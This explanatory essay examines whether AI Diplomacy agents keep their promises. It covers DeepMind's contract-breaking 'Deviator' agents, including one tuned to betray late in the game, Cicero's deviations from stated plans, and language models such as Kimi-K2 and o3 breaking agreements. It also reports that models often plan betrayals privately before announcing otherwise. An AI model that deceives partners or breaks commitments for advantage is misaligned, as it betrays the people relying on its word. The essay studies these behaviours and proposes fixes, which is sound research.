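A contract between players i and j is a pair of restrictions, D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the set of actions player i may still choose. In one of the paper's examples, Red may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move its unit in Brest to Gascony. Each contract covers only the coming turn.

The researchers tried two forms of negotiation. In the simpler one, Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace. Under it, neither player may attack the other's units, enter or stay in the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose it, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its chances of winning.

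In the other form, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each agent can accept only one contract a turn, so a greedy offer will probably lose to another player's. The agents therefore look for deals where the product of the two players' gains is high, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. A deal that gives each side three percentage points scores 9, while one that gives the proposer five and the partner one scores 5.

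Agents called Baseline Negotiators always keep their contracts. Once such an agent has agreed to a restriction R, it replaces its policy π with

π_R(a) = π(a) / Σ π(a′), summed over all a′ in R, if a is in R, and 0 otherwise

The agent then picks the best action it can find among those that remain. This is a commitment in the strict sense, because gains from forbidden actions can't affect its choice.

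Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mixture of agents. Baseline Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that chose moves the same way but could not communicate. With peace contracts alone, they won at most 56% more often.

The researchers then added agents that agree to contracts but can break them. A Simple Deviator chooses its action as if it had never made the contract. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its own best action would gain more than the best action the contract allows. Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

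In choosing orders, Cicero is closer to a Conditional Deviator than to a Baseline Negotiator. Like a Deviator, it compares keeping its word with breaking it, but it needs a somewhat larger gain before it deviates, about 1.35 percentage points in the earlier example. The two differ more in how they negotiate. A Deviator accepts a contract without considering whether it will comply, whereas Cicero's designers tied its statements about its own orders to its current plan.

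### What sanctions achieved and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues gave other agents ways to respond to a broken contract. A Binary Negotiator makes no further agreements with the player who broke it for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make that player lose. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ, with α = 1

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning and Vⱼ is the deviator's. Both kinds react only when a player breaks a contract with them, and they treat everyone else as a Baseline Negotiator would.

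Shunning greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, but they could still come out ahead when few players shunned them. Sanctions worked better. In games with more Sanctioning Agents than Deviators, the Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

Under this formula, a Sanctioning Agent will also accept a lower chance of winning in order to punish a deviator. Suppose its best ordinary move would leave it with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 25%, while a hostile move would leave them with 17% and 20%. The ordinary move scores −5 and the hostile one −3, so the agent attacks and gives up three percentage points of its own chances. The other five players gain the eight points that the agent and the deviator lose, so they benefit from the punishment without giving up any of their own chances.

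That gives each agent a reason to leave punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because imposing sanctions hurts an agent more when more players break contracts, and agents that kept learning might stop imposing them. DeepMind's summary of the work, *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), suggests that lasting cooperation may also need repeated games or a reputation system.

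The researchers also looked for the best time to betray a Sanctioning Agent. A Learned Deviator keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. Under Propose-Choose, it kept 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0% more often.

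These agents kept nearly all their contracts but were unreliable when the stakes were highest. Under the peace protocol, the average betrayal came on turn 82 of games that lasted about 101 turns, and the Learned Deviator won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. It chose favourable moments to do so, so it might have won many of those games anyway. Still, a partner who judged it by its record would have trusted it most just before the betrayal. Kramár and colleagues point out that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way.

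### Language models without a planner

A contract between DeepMind's agents is a set of actions, so it is easy to tell whether an agent has broken it. The general-purpose language models that began playing full Diplomacy in 2025 make promises in ordinary English, as Cicero did, but they have no separate planner.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the same model writes a power's messages and chooses its orders. After each turn's talks, the model is prompted to summarise what it has agreed, list the moves it intends to make, and state "whether you intend to fulfil" the agreed ones. It is also told that it won't have the full conversation when it writes its orders, so it has to include anything important in the summary. A private diary carries notes into later turns, along with a rating of every other power from enemy to ally.

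The model can therefore record its promises, but only in its own words, and no part of the program checks its orders against that record. A model that has promised support can write in its summary that it will not give that support.

To measure how often models kept their promises, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o pick out the promises and sort them into four types, and another judge whether the next orders kept them. They tested four models, each playing France in eight games. The table shows the share of promises broken.

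| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The two approximate totals combine the rate for each type of promise with the number of promises of that type. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as the others, but this explains little of its high total, which would still have been about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises.

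These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76% because that figure is a share of all its messages, not just its promises. The judges' ratings are also rough. In a check on 50 messages, judges running at different settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models had learned which promises would limit them most and broke those, but it seems at least as likely that some promises were harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and weaker models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct order supporting another player's move, and the standard prompt did not list those orders. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and most models rarely used supports. The judges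 counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes.

The study presents one example as calculated betrayal, but it could also be forgetfulness. In the fall of 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies and offered talks about a demilitarised zone in return. Italy complied, and France invaded in the spring of 1908. The diary entry quoted in the study explains why moving from Tuscany to Rome is a good move but doesn't mention the agreement, so it can't show whether the model took it into account or lost track of it.

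Alex Duffy, the study's lead author, also built AI Diplomacy, a series of public matches between language models run by the media company Every. In its launch note on Product Hunt, the team says it tested 18 models, OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, and Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Every also describes the Claude models as unable to stop cooperating when their survival depended on deception. These descriptions don't include counts of kept and broken promises, but they suggest that a language model can keep its agreements without a rule forcing it to, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

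The later study gives a different impression of o3, which stayed on good terms with other powers while it grew. The researchers wondered whether reluctance to attack friends was slowing it down. When they removed negotiation, its lead over Kimi-K2 rose from 0.65 to 3.1 points on the study's scoring scale. This fits their explanation, but they ran only 20 games in each condition and did not measure how often o3 kept its promises.

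Other studies of language models in Diplomacy address different questions. One experiment in *Richelieu* (2024) tests whether an agent can work out the other players' true intentions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) treats talk about one's planned moves as one of several negotiating tactics and relates these tactics to success in the game.

The clearest measurement of when a model decides to break its word comes from outside Diplomacy. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in groups, for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. This was true of more than 90% of departures in the conditions with the most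 deception.

So when these models broke their word, they had usually planned to before making the announcement, whereas Cicero's design allowed a statement that was true when sent to become false later. Honesty depended heavily on the game, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one and deviate from its announcements almost every time in another. Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round. A version of Cicero that always kept its word would face the same problem among players who did not.

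### Changes that would bind Cicero

Suppose Cicero, playing England, has promised that its army in Ruhr will support France's attack on Munich, and then finds that the army could take undefended Belgium instead. The table shows what Cicero would do under four changes to its design. The numbers are invented, and Cicero's existing preference for its stated plan is worth 1.35 percentage points in every case.

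| Design | Belgium gains 3 points | Belgium gains 7 points | Belgium gains 3 points on the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero as published | Takes Belgium | Takes Belgium | Takes Belgium |
| Actions that break a promise removed | Supports France | Supports France | Supports France |
| Penalty of 5 points for each broken promise | Supports France | Takes Belgium | Supports France |
| Value function that expects to lose 4 points of future score | Supports France | Takes Belgium | Takes Belgium |
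| Required warning | Takes Belgium, warns France | Takes Belgium, warns France | Takes Belgium, warns France |

The strongest of these changes is to remove the actions that break a promise, as DeepMind's Baseline Negotiators already do. Cicero would go through its list of 35 actions and delete every one without the promised support. If too few remained, it would draw more that included that support. In a league like Meta's, all seven machines would need the same up-to-date list of promises.

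It is hard to decide what Cicero has promised. An intent covers all of its units, but a message usually mentions only one or two. If Cicero had to keep to the whole intent, its first message of the turn would fix all its orders, and it could no longer adapt them to what other players said. If it were bound only by what it wrote, it would need a program to translate English into orders. The detector in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* was wrong about half the time when it flagged a broken commitment, and similar errors could force Cicero to make moves it had never promised.

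Cicero would also need to evaluate promises before making them. DeepMind's agents estimate a contract's value before proposing it, but Cicero has no such step. It writes messages to suit its current plan and can change the plan later. If its promises were binding, it might promise Italy that the army in Trieste will stay there and then be unable to defend Budapest against Russia. It might also make conflicting promises to two players.

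Even with these problems solved, other players could exploit a Cicero that always kept its promises. The Conditional Deviators' results show how much a player can gain from a partner who never breaks an agreement. A promise that lapsed if France broke its side of the deal would reduce the danger, but not on the turn of the betrayal, because both players' orders take effect at the same time.

A penalty would leave Cicero a way out in an emergency. It would choose the action with the highest value of

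u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a) − κ · b(a)

The first two terms are Cicero's existing rule, b(a) is the number of promised orders missing from the action, and κ is the penalty for each missing order. Adding this penalty would work better than raising the anchor strength, because it applies only to Cicero's own promises. Russia's false thanks for a convoy that England never offered would not trigger it. The penalty also would not depend on how many different actions kept the promise.

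This is a proposal. The closest thing to it in DeepMind's experiments is the Learned Deviator's threshold for the gain from breaking a contract, which DeepMind tuned to win games, not to protect the agent's partners. How much expected score Cicero gave up would depend on κ. If κ were five points, Cicero would sometimes give up almost that much to keep a single promise, and a partner would still have to worry that it would break a promise for a larger gain. A partner who didn't know κ couldn't tell how large that gain would have to be.

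Either change would cover a promise about next year only if Cicero kept a record of it. The record could list who made each promise and to whom, which orders or regions it covered, any conditions, and when it expired. If the planner checked the record every turn, the ban or the penalty would also apply to long-term agreements. For the agreement about the Channel, it would apply to any action that sent a fleet there. The record alone would not bind Cicero, because the planner could still choose orders that broke a recorded promise.

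The diaries in *Democratizing Diplomacy* are an informal version of such a record, and DeepMind's defensive agents remember which players have broken contracts with them. A record that restricts Cicero's planner over several turns remains a proposal. The restrictions would hurt Cicero's play more as promises accumulated, especially because it plans only one turn ahead and could not estimate in 1901 the value of helping Italy in 1902.

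The record would also need a rule about who can cancel a promise. If Cicero owes support to France, only France should be able to release Cicero from that promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language-model agents on this in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had made them to released them. Larger models, and those that reason before they answer, dropped a promise when anyone told them to directly. Nearly all of them resumed it if a bystander told them to. The conversations were scripted and only in English, but the results suggest that designers should put the rule in the program and not rely on a language model to infer it. Otherwise Russia could cancel Cicero's promise to France by telling Cicero that France no longer needed its help.

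With a value function that took reputation into account, Cicero would keep a promise because it expected to do better by keeping it. Along with the board and recent orders, the function's input would include which promises each player had kept or broken and who knew about it. If broken promises led to worse results in training, the expected score of taking Belgium would fall, and the existing planner would need no new rule.

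Training such a function would take a lot of computing power, because the simulated games would have to include promises, which Meta's researchers left out of self-play to reduce computation. Formal contracts would take less computation to simulate than conversations, but the simulated players would also have to react to broken promises as people do. If they were Baseline Negotiators, who never retaliate, the function would learn that breaking a contract is advantageous. If they were Sanctioning Agents, it would probably learn the same strategy that the Learned Deviator reached through tuning, which is to keep nearly every promise and break one late in the game.

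DeepMind's experiments tested part of this idea. The Learned Deviator takes into account how strongly others could retaliate, but its value function stayed fixed and included no information about reputation. In a league like Meta's, a reputation would be worth less as the end of the game approached, and nothing on the last turn. Letting players recognise Cicero from one game to the next would help, but it would remove the anonymity that Meta's researchers wanted.

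### A required warning

Cicero could be made to compare its new orders, after each round of planning, with what it had told each player that turn. If they differed, it would have to message that player, whatever the message scheduler predicted. This would keep its reports of its plans up to date, but it would not bind Cicero to anything.

The warning would also have to bypass the value filter, which tends to block messages that reveal an attack. This change, too, is only a proposal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents it as strategic innovation that Cicero sometimes stayed silent when an honest reply would have hurt it, but the filter was designed to have much the same effect.

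Having to give a warning would obviously take away Cicero's advantage of surprise. In the earlier example with Austria and Italy, suppose Cicero has told Italy it will leave Venice alone, and estimates that the Italian army is equally likely to hold or to leave for Piedmont. Attacking Venice is worth 19% to Cicero and attacking Turkey 18%, so it plans to attack Venice and has to warn Italy. If the warning makes Italy 90% likely to hold, attacking Venice is worth only 15% and attacking Turkey 17.2%, so Cicero replans and goes back to attacking Turkey.

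Here the warning protects Italy about as well as a promise would have, because the attack depended on surprise. A warning would not protect a neighbour too weak to defend itself even with notice. France, waiting for support into Munich, would still lose that support but could use its own army for something else.

A warning is useful only if it arrives in time for the other player to change their orders. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so it would have to stop changing its plan perhaps a minute before the deadline. During that minute its stated orders would be fixed, so it could not respond to a late threat from Russia.
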